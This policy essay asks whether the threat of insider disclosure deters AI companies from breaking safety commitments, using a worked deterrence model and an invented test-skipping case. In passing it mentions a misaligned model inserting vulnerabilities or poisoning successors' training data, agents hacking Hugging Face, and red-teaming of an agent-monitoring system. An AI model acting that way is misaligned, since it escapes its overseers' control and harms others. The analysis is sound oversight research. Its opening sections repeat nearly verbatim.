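# Does the threat of insider disclosure make AI companies behave better?

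## What a disclosure threat is, and what it could change

AI companies make public promises about safety, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, or stopping work if a risk grows too large. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company keeps such a promise, but its own staff often can, and any of them might tell a regulator, a journalist or an independent researcher. Company leaders know this. People who follow the industry disagree about whether that knowledge pushes leaders to keep their promises or makes them careful about who finds out when they don't.

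In an invented case, a company has promised on its website to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone break into computer networks. Its next model is due out on Monday, but the test needs another three weeks. A competitor has just launched something similar, and the engineers who built the model are fairly sure it would pass. If the company skips the test, twenty employees will know: the team that runs it, the managers who approve releases, a lawyer, and a few engineers who would notice that there are no results.

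The promise about the test is a safety commitment, meaning any public promise by an AI company about testing, security, pausing or reporting, whether voluntary or required by law. The twenty employees are insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who know something about a company's conduct that outsiders do not. An insider who tells a regulator, the company's board, a journalist, the public or an external evaluator that the test never happened is making a disclosure, whether or not the law allows it. An external evaluator is an independent body with access to a company's models or staff to check its safety claims. One example is METR, a nonprofit that focuses on the risk of humans losing control of AI, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

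The disclosure threat is the chance of a disclosure as the leaders perceive it when they decide what to do about the test. They can badly misjudge that chance, either by assuming that furious employees are loyal or by worrying about employees who are. Research on crime also has to deal with the difference between real and perceived risk. In an overview of deterrence, NSI (2024) separates studies that compare whole populations, such as states with and without the death penalty, from studies that ask whether individuals who rate their own risk of punishment as higher commit fewer crimes. The population studies often assume that people weigh risks rationally, but they never measure what anyone believes the risk to be. At a company, a new law or hotline can raise the real chance of disclosure without the leaders noticing, and a headline about a leak at a rival can frighten leaders whose own staff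 would never talk.

How the leaders respond to the threat also depends on whether anyone would believe the insider and act on the story, and on how much that would hurt compared with a three-week delay. We can weigh these guesses against each other with a simple numerical model.

### Detection and deterrence

Detection means finding misconduct that has happened, for example when an engineer tells a newspaper that the company skipped the test. With deterrence, leaders avoid misconduct because they expect exposure. They might want to skip the test, but think about the twenty people who would know and postpone the release, which leaves nothing to disclose.

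Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, set out the usual economic reasoning on deterrence. If whistleblowers raise the rate at which crimes are detected, the expected punishment for committing one rises, and fewer people are inclined to try. They regard deterrence as the ideal result of policy, since preventing a crime costs far less than prosecuting and punishing it. The law professor Dennis Ventry, quoted by the National Whistleblower Center, makes the same argument about tax. He says a good whistleblower programme raises both the chance of detection and the likely penalty, which are the variables that matter most in the traditional models of why people pay their taxes.

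Deterrence also matters in AI because detection can come too late to prevent harm. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where they could date its end it had typically lasted about three years, so a tip could still stop some of it. But a skipped test of an AI model is over in a day, and many people may be using the model by the time an insider decides to report it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot take them back.

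Deterrence is hard to see. Suppose the company releases its model three weeks late, with the test results attached. Its leaders may think the test matters, or they may have been afraid of the twenty. A large customer may have asked for the results, or the servers may not have been ready. A commitment kept out of fear looks the same as one kept out of conviction, and the leaders have good reason to claim conviction. HCSS's *Dancing In The Dark* (2023) describes the same problem in military strategy, where it is difficult to work out why an adversary has refrained from attacking.

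Counting disclosures can't show whether the threat works. If no employee of an AI company speaks up for a year, the threat may be working so well that there is nothing to report. It is equally possible that companies are hiding things successfully, or that staff are too frightened or too comfortable to talk. Studies of whistleblowers can't answer the question either, because they start with cases in which somebody spoke up. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their 30 cases, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, include only successful tips.

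In at least 67% of the cases in the sample, the organisation had been the subject of whistleblowing before, and in at least 53% it would be again. Exposure may teach organisations little, but their size could also explain the repeats. The median organisation had roughly 38,000 employees, and among that many people somebody will probably find something to report however well the leaders behave. Without a comparison, I can't tell how much organisations learn from exposure.

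## What a disclosure threat is, and what it could change

AI companies make public promises about safety, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, or stopping work if a risk grows too large. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company keeps such a promise, but its staff often can, and any of them might tell a regulator, a journalist or an independent researcher. Company leaders know this, and people who follow the industry disagree about how it affects them. It may push leaders to keep their promises, or it may make them careful about who finds out when they don't.

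Suppose a company has promised on its website to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone break into computer networks. The next model is due out on Monday, but the test needs another three weeks. A competitor has just launched something similar, and the engineers who built the new model are fairly sure it would pass. If the company skips the test, twenty employees will know: the team that runs it, the managers who approve releases, a lawyer, and a few engineers who would notice the missing results.

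The promise about the test is a safety commitment, meaning any public promise by an AI company about testing, security, pausing or reporting, whether voluntary or required by law. The twenty employees are insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who know something about a company's conduct that outsiders do not. If one of them tells a regulator, the company's board, a journalist, the public or an external evaluator that the test never happened, that is a disclosure, whether or not the law allows it. An external evaluator is an independent body with access to a company's models or staff so that it can check safety claims. One example is METR, a nonprofit that, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), focuses on the risk of humans losing control of AI.

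The disclosure threat is how likely leaders think a disclosure is when they decide what to do about the test. They can be badly wrong. Twenty furious employees pose no threat, in this sense, to a chief executive who assumes that everyone is loyal. Research on crime has to deal with the same gap between actual and perceived risk. NSI (2024), an overview of deterrence, separates studies that compare whole populations, such as states with and without the death penalty, from studies that ask whether individuals who rate their own risk of punishment as higher commit fewer crimes. The population studies often assume that people weigh risks rationally, but they do not measure how large people believe the risks are. At a company, a new law or hotline can raise the actual chance of disclosure without leaders noticing, and a headline about a leak at a rival can frighten leaders whose own staff would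 never talk.

The leaders' response to the threat also depends on whether anyone would believe the insider and act on the story, and on how much that would hurt compared with a three-week delay. A simple numerical model can weigh these guesses against each other.

### Detection and deterrence

Detection finds misconduct that has already happened, such as when the company skips the test and an engineer tells a newspaper. Deterrence prevents misconduct because leaders expect exposure. For example, leaders who would like to skip the test might think about the twenty people who would know and postpone the release, so there is nothing to disclose.

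In *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) set out the usual economic reasoning that if whistleblowers bring a larger share of crimes to light, committing a crime becomes riskier and fewer people try. They regard deterrence as the ideal result of policy because preventing a crime costs far less than prosecuting and punishing it. The law professor Dennis Ventry, quoted by the National Whistleblower Center, similarly argues that a good tax whistleblower programme raises both the chance of detection and the likelihood of a penalty, the variables that matter most in traditional models of tax deterrence.

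AI gives a further reason to care about deterrence, because detection can come too late. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, so a tip could still stop it. Where they could date its end, it had typically lasted about three years. By contrast, a skipped test is over in a day, and by the time an insider decides to report it, a great many people may be using the model. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot take them back.

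Deterrence is hard to observe. Suppose the company releases its model three weeks late, with the test results attached. Its leaders may think the test matters, or they may have been afraid of the twenty. A large customer may have asked for the results, or the servers may not have been ready. A commitment kept out of fear looks the same as one kept out of conviction, and the leaders have good reason to say it was conviction. Military strategists face the same problem when an adversary refrains from attacking, because it is difficult to work out why. HCSS's *Dancing In The Dark* (2023) compares this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that did not bark.

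Counting disclosures does not show whether the threat works. A year in which no employee of an AI company speaks up could mean that the threat works so well that there is nothing to report. It could equally mean that companies are hiding things successfully, or that staff are too frightened or too comfortable to talk. Studies of whistleblowers can't settle the matter either, because they begin with cases in which somebody spoke. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that the cases include only successful tips.

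In at least 67% of the cases in their sample, the organisation had been the subject of whistleblowing before, and in at least 53% it would be again. This is weak evidence that organisations learn little from exposure, because the median organisation had roughly 38,000 employees, and among that many people somebody will probably find something to report however well the leaders behave. A sounder test would compare the behaviour of companies for which the threat of disclosure rose with that of similar companies for which it did not.

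### What leaders can do when they expect scrutiny

Leaders of the invented company who take the threat seriously have four options.

1. Keep the commitment. They postpone the release and run the test.
2. Break it and accept the risk. They release on Monday and take no precautions, betting that none of the twenty will talk or that the story would blow over.
3. Break it and hide it. They release on Monday and arrange things so that fewer people can tell, or prove, what happened.
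4. Weaken it. They change "before every release" to "where appropriate" on the website, and then release on Monday without breaking anything.

Only a company that keeps the commitment is certain to test the model before people use it. Expecting scrutiny may make people more likely to keep such a commitment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. But unlike an audit, a disclosure has no set date or auditor, and leaders in a hurry can easily persuade themselves that it won't happen.

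A concealment response is any step that makes exposure less likely or less damaging without changing the conduct itself. One example is compartmentalisation, which means restricting information to the few people whom leaders judge to need it. The company might tell five people about the skipped test instead of twenty. Another is loyalty screening, which means hiring, promoting, assigning, rewarding or dismissing people partly by how unlikely they seem to disclose. The company might give the release to managers who seem unlikely to talk. A third is record thinning, which means keeping sensitive matters out of writing, in vague wording or under legal privilege, so that a disclosure is harder to prove. The minutes might record that the meeting "reviewed evaluation status", and the frank discussion might take place only with the lawyer in the room.

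If leaders respond by hiding what they do, a stronger threat can leave outsiders worse off than a weaker one, because the company still skips the test and fewer people know. Agisilaou (2013) modelled a similar problem in cartels, where price-fixing firms can spend money to avoid detection under a leniency programme, which offers lower fines to firms that confess. A programme designed without considering that spending may deter too little price-fixing.

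Some of these steps have innocent explanations. A company that fears theft of its model weights has good reason to restrict access to them, and an outsider who sees only that fewer people have information will find it hard to tell whether the purpose is security or concealment. The definition depends on a step's effect, and leaders may have several motives at once.

Weakening the commitment is the easiest option to overlook, because a company can do it openly and may break no rule. It can also do it early, by promising less in the first place. Charnock and colleagues say one benefit of disclosing safety practices is that outsiders can check later claims against the record, but a cautious lawyer could see that as a reason to disclose fewer promises. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed said they worried that the company might walk back a recent promise to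 give outside evaluators more access. KJZZ reported that OpenAI says it stands by the promise.

### Why so much depends on insiders

The threat of insider disclosure would matter much less if outsiders could observe AI companies directly, as they can in some dangerous industries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before they begin testing. AI companies are supervised far less closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, says that most information about how developers work comes from the developers themselves, by choice or by obligation. Employees who speak out are an exception, because they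 provide information that does not come through the company.

Once the model is public, independent researchers can probe it, and they may discover that it does help people break into networks. That would show that the model is dangerous, but not that the company skipped the test, since the company might have run it and missed the problem. Outsiders can tell even less about security. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it was unclear as of June 2025 whether the leading developers followed some practices for protecting model weights, including access controls and the detection of insider threats.

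Some models never reach the public, or have not reached it yet. Suppose the invented company drops the Monday launch and gives the model to its own engineers, who use it to write code and run experiments. No customers or reviewers would be able to try it and report problems. Kwon and Casper argue that governments and the public cannot reliably determine which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, or whether the company follows its stated safety protocols. Internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research inside a company could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. California now requires developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal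 use to the state, but Kwon and Casper find no independent way to verify them.

Insiders can see much of this early. LawAI, a group that works on law and AI, notes in its case for protecting employees that they often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government hears of it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that without effective government oversight, staff at AI companies are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories were arguing for their own freedom to speak, and the letter predates California's reporting rules, but its description of what insiders know and outsiders don't still largely holds.

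Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* goes further, calling whistleblowing likely the only way to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. This is a little too strong, because external evaluators also find problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. But in both cases the evaluators depended on the company for access, and an evaluator who reads the records will miss whatever nobody wrote down.

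*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) gives two reasons why insiders who see misconduct may not report it: they feel torn between their values and their loyalty, or they fear retaliation. Transformer adds that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. All twenty employees might know about the skipped test and say nothing, and their leaders might expect them to stay silent.

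### Three positions

Some people think leaders keep more of their commitments when they expect insiders to expose them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin credits part of the success of outside pressure to companies' fear that their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys". Others think leaders who expect exposure tell fewer people, favour loyal staff and write less down, and go on breaking commitments in secret. Still others think the threat is too weak to matter, because few insiders would speak and little would happen if they did. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and skipping a voluntary test may not be illegal.

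## The case that the threat makes AI companies keep their commitments

The argument that the threat of disclosure disciplines AI companies depends on many people knowing when a company breaks a promise, and on exposure harming the company much more than keeping the promise would. If both are true, even a small chance that any one employee will talk can be enough to deter the company, so the argument doesn't require insiders to be unusually brave.

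### The basic calculation

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. An offence becomes less attractive if the gain shrinks, the chance of conviction rises or the punishment gets harsher. In the simplest version, people care only about the average outcome, so they offend when the gain is larger than the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A one-in-four chance of an $800 fine would deter such a person from an offence that gains them $150, because the fine costs $200 on average.

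At the invented company, where leaders are deciding whether to skip a three-week test, the chance of punishment depends on the twenty employees who would know. The calculation needs five numbers, all of them made up:

- G, the gain from breaking the commitment, is $50m. This is what the company earns by launching on Monday instead of three weeks later.
- n, the number of people who know, is 20.
- p, each person's chance of disclosing, is 2%.
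- q, the chance that outsiders believe a disclosure and act on it, is 0.6.
- L, the company's loss if they do, is $300m.

Each of the twenty is 98% likely to stay silent. The chance that all of them do is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is 67%, so there is a 33% chance that at least one person discloses. Multiplying that by q gives a 20% chance that skipping the test ends badly, and 20% of $300m is about $60m. As a formula:

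expected loss = [1 − (1 − p)^n] × q × L

The company runs the test because $60m is more than the $50m it would gain by skipping it. Nobody has disclosed anything, and each of the twenty was very unlikely to. Had the leaders skipped the test, they would have had a four-in-five chance of getting away with it.

The expected loss depends heavily on how many people know. If only one person knew, it would be $3.6m and the leaders could ignore it. With sixteen it is just under $50m, and with seventeen it outweighs the gain. Building and releasing a large AI model takes many people, so the expected loss will often exceed the gain even if each employee is unlikely to talk.

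Relying on insiders is also a cheap way to raise the chance of catching misconduct, because they already know what happened. Becker points out that governments usually have to spend more on police, judges and juries to raise the conviction rate, and he thinks this helps explain why some countries have combined a low chance of capture with savage punishments. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a law protecting whistleblowers would also require almost nothing of companies except that they don't retaliate.

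### What exposure would cost

L is the part of the calculation most open to dispute. Suppose the invented company's $300m consists of $10m in penalties, $90m in lost customers and investment, $50m from tougher laws, and $150m from staff who leave or refuse to join.

The penalties in this calculation are small because the law is uncertain. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold doubt that anyone could say with confidence whether this is illegal, although after a disaster a prosecutor might find a charge that would hold up in court. California, New York and Illinois have since passed AI safety laws, so some broken promises now carry a legal risk that they didn't in early 2025. The argument doesn't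 depend on fines, though, because even with no penalties the expected loss would be $58m and the company would still run the test.

A hospital or bank that buys an AI model relies partly on the developer's word about how it tested the model, and might go elsewhere if that word proved false. We can only guess how many customers would leave. Investors can react faster, at least when a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic held its initial public offering in late 2026. A listed company that secretly breaks a promise may also be misleading its shareholders, which is a more familiar legal problem than skipping an AI safety test.

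Exposure can also bring new laws. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold, the controversy helped to persuade lawmakers that AI whistleblowers needed protection, and senators from both parties introduced a bill the following year. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 with dire warnings about the technology, lawmakers also took notice, KJZZ reported. But a new law usually applies to a company's rivals as well, so leaders have less reason to fear it than a loss their company alone would bear.

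Losing staff is a cost of that second sort, since the people who leave may well go to a rival. The $150m could represent thirty researchers resigning, if each costs $5m to replace in pay, recruitment and lost time. If none of them left, L would fall to $150m and the expected loss to $30m, and the company would skip the test.

### The fear of becoming "the bad guys"

Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants more employees to object loudly inside AI companies and sometimes to quit and speak publicly, and more journalists to uncover what the companies would rather keep quiet. He calls the record of such work "pretty remarkable" given how little effort has gone into it. He credits this to the many people in the companies who want to do the right thing, and to the companies' fear that looking like "the bad guys" to their own staff would make it harder to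 hire and keep the people they need.

The company also has to consider that, beyond the twenty employees who know about the skipped test, thousands more would learn about it from a newspaper and might resign. They know how releases normally work and can ask colleagues what happened, so they may well believe a true story that the public would dismiss. Some of them probably took the job, or turned down a better-paid one, because they thought the company was careful.

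Staff at AI companies have power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. 80,000 Hours reported that most of the staff threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was. But the staff were backing a leader whom the board had accused of not being consistently candid with it. So although the episode is good evidence that leaders should fear losing their staff, it does little to show that staff would leave over a broken safety promise.

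Some people have left over safety. In February 2026, Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week of each other. Many more have shown that they are worried. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi quotes a rough guess by Jasmine Wang, one of the signatories, that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading AI companies. Signing was fairly safe, since some executives were also calling for a slowdown. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice, and nobody knows how many of the signatories would do it.

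OpenAI's exit agreements fit Wiblin's account only partly. After the press exposed them, OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, as one would expect of a company afraid of its own staff. But it had kept using the agreements even though many people must have known about them, since every departing employee who received one did. Perhaps the leaders thought the chance that any one of them would talk was close to zero, because the agreements themselves discouraged it.

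Wiblin also describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic promoted privately and that would have made it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous project. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft. Wiblin thinks the revision still leaves out the most important change. Here too, the company acted after exposure, which is weaker evidence of deterrence than if it had held back beforehand. Wiblin urges Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure. He may be right that this would work, but he is an advocate and he chose the cases he describes.

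### Executives who can't see everything

This section has so far considered cases where a company's leaders decide whether to break a promise, so they know if it is broken. In a company of several thousand people, a lower-level manager might skip a promised test without telling the leaders. The manager gets the credit for launching on time, while the company bears most of the loss if the story comes out.

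Suppose the company makes fifty decisions like this a year, managers break the commitment in three of them, and twenty different people know about each of the three. The chance that somebody discloses at least one is 70%. With the same q and L, and counting one $300m loss however many of the three come out, the company's expected loss is about $126m. The chief executive does not know which three decisions broke the commitment, and asking managers is unlikely to reveal them.

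A chief executive in this position has reason to tighten controls across all fifty decisions. The company could build a release system that blocks any launch without test results, or require someone outside the project to approve each launch. Such controls also catch lapses by managers who never considered whistleblowers. This argument rests on incentives, which could instead lead a worried executive to restrict what staff can see and say, since that might be easier.

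The threat also helps employees who complain inside the company. Only half of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied went outside the organisation with their first report, but over 80% had done so by their last. Karl Koch, who founded a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that more than 70% of people who report to the US financial regulator, the SEC, had first raised the matter internally. So when an engineer tells her manager "we promised to run this test", he has a chance to fix the problem and can guess that she might go outside if he doesn't. If he postpones the release, outsiders may never hear of the argument.

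### Promises as a yardstick

It is hard for an insider to judge whether a worry about a model is serious enough to report, and reasonable colleagues may disagree. In a survey by Koch's organisation, a whistleblowing charity, roughly half of the insiders who responded were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. People who answer such a survey may not be typical, but other insiders probably find the judgement hard too.

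When a company has published a commitment, the employee can compare what it said it would do with what it did, without having to prove that the new model is dangerous. The invented company's website promises a test before every release, but the company did not test the new model. A junior engineer, or a journalist or regulator with no technical training, can see that as well as a senior scientist can.

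A clear promise therefore raises both p and q. If the company had promised only to "take safety seriously", outsiders might act on half as many disclosures. That would lower q from 0.6 to 0.3 and the expected loss from $60m to $30m. If q stays at 0.6 but insiders are unsure whether there is anything to report, so that p is 1%, the expected loss is $33m. Either change makes skipping the test worthwhile. A company expects to lose less by breaking a vague promise, which is one reason the laws that make companies publish safety plans matter to this argument. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's draft bill would have barred states from requiring such plans.

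A company's commitments may also help an insider legally. The Senate bill that Bullock and Arnold describe would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the government, even if the company has broken no law. They expect it would not cover highly speculative fears. A report that the company released a model without the cybersecurity test it had promised, and that it knew why the test mattered, is far more specific than a general sense that things are moving too fast.

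Rivals could use the same yardstick. Part of the $50m gain in the example comes from not falling behind a competitor that has just launched a similar model. Koch says he first became interested in whistleblowing because of this kind of race. Companies that compete repeatedly would all be better off if they could trust one another's statements about speed and safety, but they can't cooperate without a way to tell who is keeping to them. Beri and Baker make the same argument about countries, which have less reason to cheat on an AI agreement if a whistleblower programme makes others more likely to find out. If the company in the example were confident that its competitor had spent three weeks on its own test, waiting would cost it less, and G might be $30m rather than $50m. A much weaker threat would then be enough to make it wait.

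### When colleagues all stay silent

The calculation assumes that each of the twenty employees decides independently whether to speak. But they talk to each other and share managers, lawyers and a view of what happened to the last person who complained, so they may all speak or all stay silent.

The threat can be much weaker if employees' decisions to disclose are correlated. In the extreme case, where either all twenty disclose or none do, the chance of a disclosure is 2% and the expected loss is $3.6m, the same as if one person knew. In a more realistic case, the staff trust their leaders four times out of five, and nobody would talk. One time in five they are angry, and each of them has a 10% chance of disclosing. Each person is still 2% likely to disclose on average, but the chance that at least one does falls from 33% to 18%, and the expected loss falls to $32m, so the company skips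 the test.

Events at OpenAI suggest that staff do act together, both in speaking up and in staying quiet. Hundreds of them signed the same petition. Yet after the October 2026 dismissals, which OpenAI attributed to mishandled sensitive information, the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains why such a fear would spread. None of the remaining staff can tell whether the company's stated reasons are its real ones, and some of them may soon have to decide whether to raise concerns themselves.

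A defender of the threat can reply that employees who speak together are harder to ignore. In the angry mood, two of the twenty would disclose on average, and each could confirm the other's story. If that raised q to 0.9, L would need to rise only from $300m to about $320m for the company to run the test after all, and a company whose staff are that angry would probably lose more than thirty researchers. I find this reply reasonable but incomplete, because the threat would then deter leaders only if they noticed their staff's mood before acting.

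### Leaders who feel safe

Leaders may also underestimate the risk. If the chief executive thinks that each of the twenty has a 1% chance of disclosing instead of 2%, the expected loss appears to be $33m and the company skips the test. Founders who have won a lot of bets may enjoy taking them. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher sentence. He shows that, if this is true, offenders must like risk. The evidence he cites comes from seven serious crimes such as robbery and burglary, so it may not apply to executives. If it does, making disclosure more likely would deter them more than increasing the loss it causes.

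Becker answers the general worry by saying that his approach doesn't assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". Leaders only have to become more careful when exposure seems more likely or more expensive, which doesn't require working out 0.98 to the power of twenty. Their estimate of p can also be somewhat wrong without changing the decision, since the company runs the test as long as they believe p is above about 1.6%. AI executives get frequent reminders that their staff talk, including the resignations of February 2026.

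These replies address small errors, but not a leader who is sure that nobody would ever betray the company. Measurement is a better way to find out whether executives respond to a change in the threat, and there is more of it in finance and tax than in AI.

### False alarms

An insider may also disclose something untrue or trivial about a company that has kept its promises. An employee might misunderstand why a test is missing from one folder, or might be angry about a lost promotion. If companies suffer whether or not they behave well, they have less reason to behave well. The threat deters leaders from skipping the test only to the extent that they expect to lose more by skipping it than by running it.

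Suppose that even when the company runs the test, each of the twenty still has a 1% chance of making a false or trivial disclosure, which outsiders believe and act on 30% of the time. The company then has an expected loss of $16m even if it runs the test. Skipping the test adds only $43m to that loss, which is less than the $50m gain from skipping, so the company skips it. Without the false or trivial disclosures, the threat would have been strong enough to make the company run the test.

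The best reply is that a company that ran the test can prove it. If the results are on file and an external evaluator can check them, outsiders might act on only one false disclosure in ten. The expected loss for a company that ran the test would then fall to about $5m, making the test the cheaper choice again. Honest companies therefore have a reason to keep fuller records. It also helps if insiders take their concerns to people who can check them in private. The bill that Bullock and Arnold favour would protect reports made within the company or to government officials, but not to the media, partly because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

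It is hard to say how common false alarms would be. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least 87% seemed to have some moral motive. But the sample includes only successful tips, so it can't be used to estimate how often tips are mistaken.

All of these sums also assume that twenty people know about the test, and the leaders have some control over that number.

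## The case that the threat makes companies more secretive

Leaders who worry that one of twenty employees will disclose a broken promise can keep the promise, or they can break it and let fewer employees know. If hiding it is easy, the fear of disclosure may only make the company more careful about who finds out, instead of making it run the test it promised.

### The option to hide

Suppose the invented company can cut the number of people who know about the skipped test from twenty to five, at a cost of $10m. It could hand all testing to a small team that reports to the chief executive, and tell everyone else only that the model is "cleared for release". The $10m is C, the cost of concealment, which covers slower work and duplicated effort. The other numbers stay the same, including the $50m gain from launching on Monday.

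The cost of hiding is the expected loss with five people instead of twenty, plus C:

cost of hiding = [1 − (1 − p)^5] × q × L + C

The leaders compare this with the cost of breaking the promise openly, without trying to hide it from their own staff. If both costs are above $50m, they run the test. Their choice depends on p, each person's chance of disclosing.

| p | Cost of breaking the promise openly | Cost of breaking it and hiding it | What the company does |
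|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $10.5m | $12.7m | Skips the test openly |
| 2% | $60m | $27m | Skips the test and hides it |
| 5% | $115m | $51m | Runs the test |

At 0.3%, the leaders worry too little about disclosure to spend $10m on hiding. At 2%, where fear of disclosure had seemed to make the company behave, it skips the test, hides that it did, and still expects to come out $23m ahead. At 5%, secrecy is too risky even if only five people know, so the company runs the test.

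A moderate threat can therefore be worse than a weak or a strong one. The company starts hiding when p passes about 0.4% but doesn't run the test until p reaches about 4.9%. If it couldn't hide, it would run the test once p reached 1.6%. At a company where staff are very unlikely to disclose anything, a reform that makes them slightly more willing could lead the company to start hiding without doing any more testing.

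Outsiders may even learn less. If twenty employees know and each has a 0.3% chance of disclosing (p), there is a 6% chance that at least one does. When p is 1%, the company hides the information from all but five employees, and the chance falls to 5%, even though each of them is more than three times as likely to disclose. When p is 2%, the chance is nearly 10%, so outsiders are more likely to find out than when p is 0.3%. But fifteen employees who could have objected no longer know there is anything to object to.

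This argument depends on hiding being both cheap and possible. At p = 2%, the expected loss from disclosure is still $17m when five people know, so the company runs the test only if the hiding itself costs more than about $33m. If at least thirteen people had to know, hiding would cost $52m in total, including the expected loss, and the company would run the test. With twelve, the total would be $49m, and the leaders would narrowly choose to skip it. The weakest assumption is probably that a dozen people can release a large AI model without anyone else noticing that a test is missing.

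### Why heavier losses may not help

Governments or customers might respond by making exposure more costly. Doubling L to $600m would double the cost of breaking the promise openly, to $120m, but the company would still hide the breach because hiding it would cost only $45m. L would have to reach nearly $700m before the company ran the test.

*Detection Avoidance* (2006), by the law professor Sanchirico, describes how punishing an offence discourages it but also encourages the people who still commit it to spend more on not getting caught. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender facing a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 if the fine is $200,000. Sanchirico doubts that punishing concealment directly would solve the problem, because offenders would have a reason to hide less but also to better hide whatever they still concealed.

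Some economists have built models in which concealment makes tougher enforcement backfire. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, shows that tougher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests and more crime. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find that higher fines for price-fixing can lead cartels to overcharge customers by more, but only where a leniency programme is in force. Stanley (1995) argues, in a draft that lists concealment among the reasons not to set fines as high as possible, that a heavier sanction can produce more crime over a certain range. These results show that the middle range doesn't depend on one set of invented numbers, but not how often real companies fall into it.

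### Telling fewer people

A company can lower n, the number of people who know, by compartmentalising information. This works best if the company does it in advance, because people who already know about a skipped test can't forget it. The company makes perhaps fifty release decisions a year and can't predict which will be embarrassing, so it restricts information about all of them, including the ones in which everybody behaves well.

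The damage to oversight begins with the safety researchers outside the small testing team, who see the words "cleared for release" and assume that the model passed. They then decide how closely to monitor it, and how much to let it do, based on a test that never happened. The chief executive tells the board that testing is complete, and a director who wants a second opinion has only four other people to ask. An external evaluator may interview a dozen engineers who all say that the company always runs its tests. They are wrong, but because they believe it, they are more convincing than if they were lying.

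Compartmentalisation also makes innocent mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the small team does run the test, but on a version of the model from before the last round of training. An engineer on the training team would notice that the dates don't match, but she hasn't seen them. If each person who sees the results has an independent 10% chance of spotting the error, twenty people have an 88% chance of catching it and five have a 41% chance. The risk of a leak depends on the number of people in the same way, so a company that halves that risk by telling fewer people also becomes much less likely to discover its mistakes.

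How much each person sees matters as well as the number of people, since each may see only a small piece. Friebel and Guriev (2004), in *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms*, compare a company whose four units all report directly to the chief executive with one in which two supervisors each oversee two units. In the first company, each manager sees a quarter of the business and would find it hard to spot a false total for the whole. A supervisor who sees half has a better chance. They add that spy networks and criminal organisations go further and tell each manager only about their own unit, even when the units would benefit from working together. An AI company where one team trains the model, another tests it and a third writes the public report could limit what each team sees in much the same way, without anyone planning it.

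### Choosing people who won't talk

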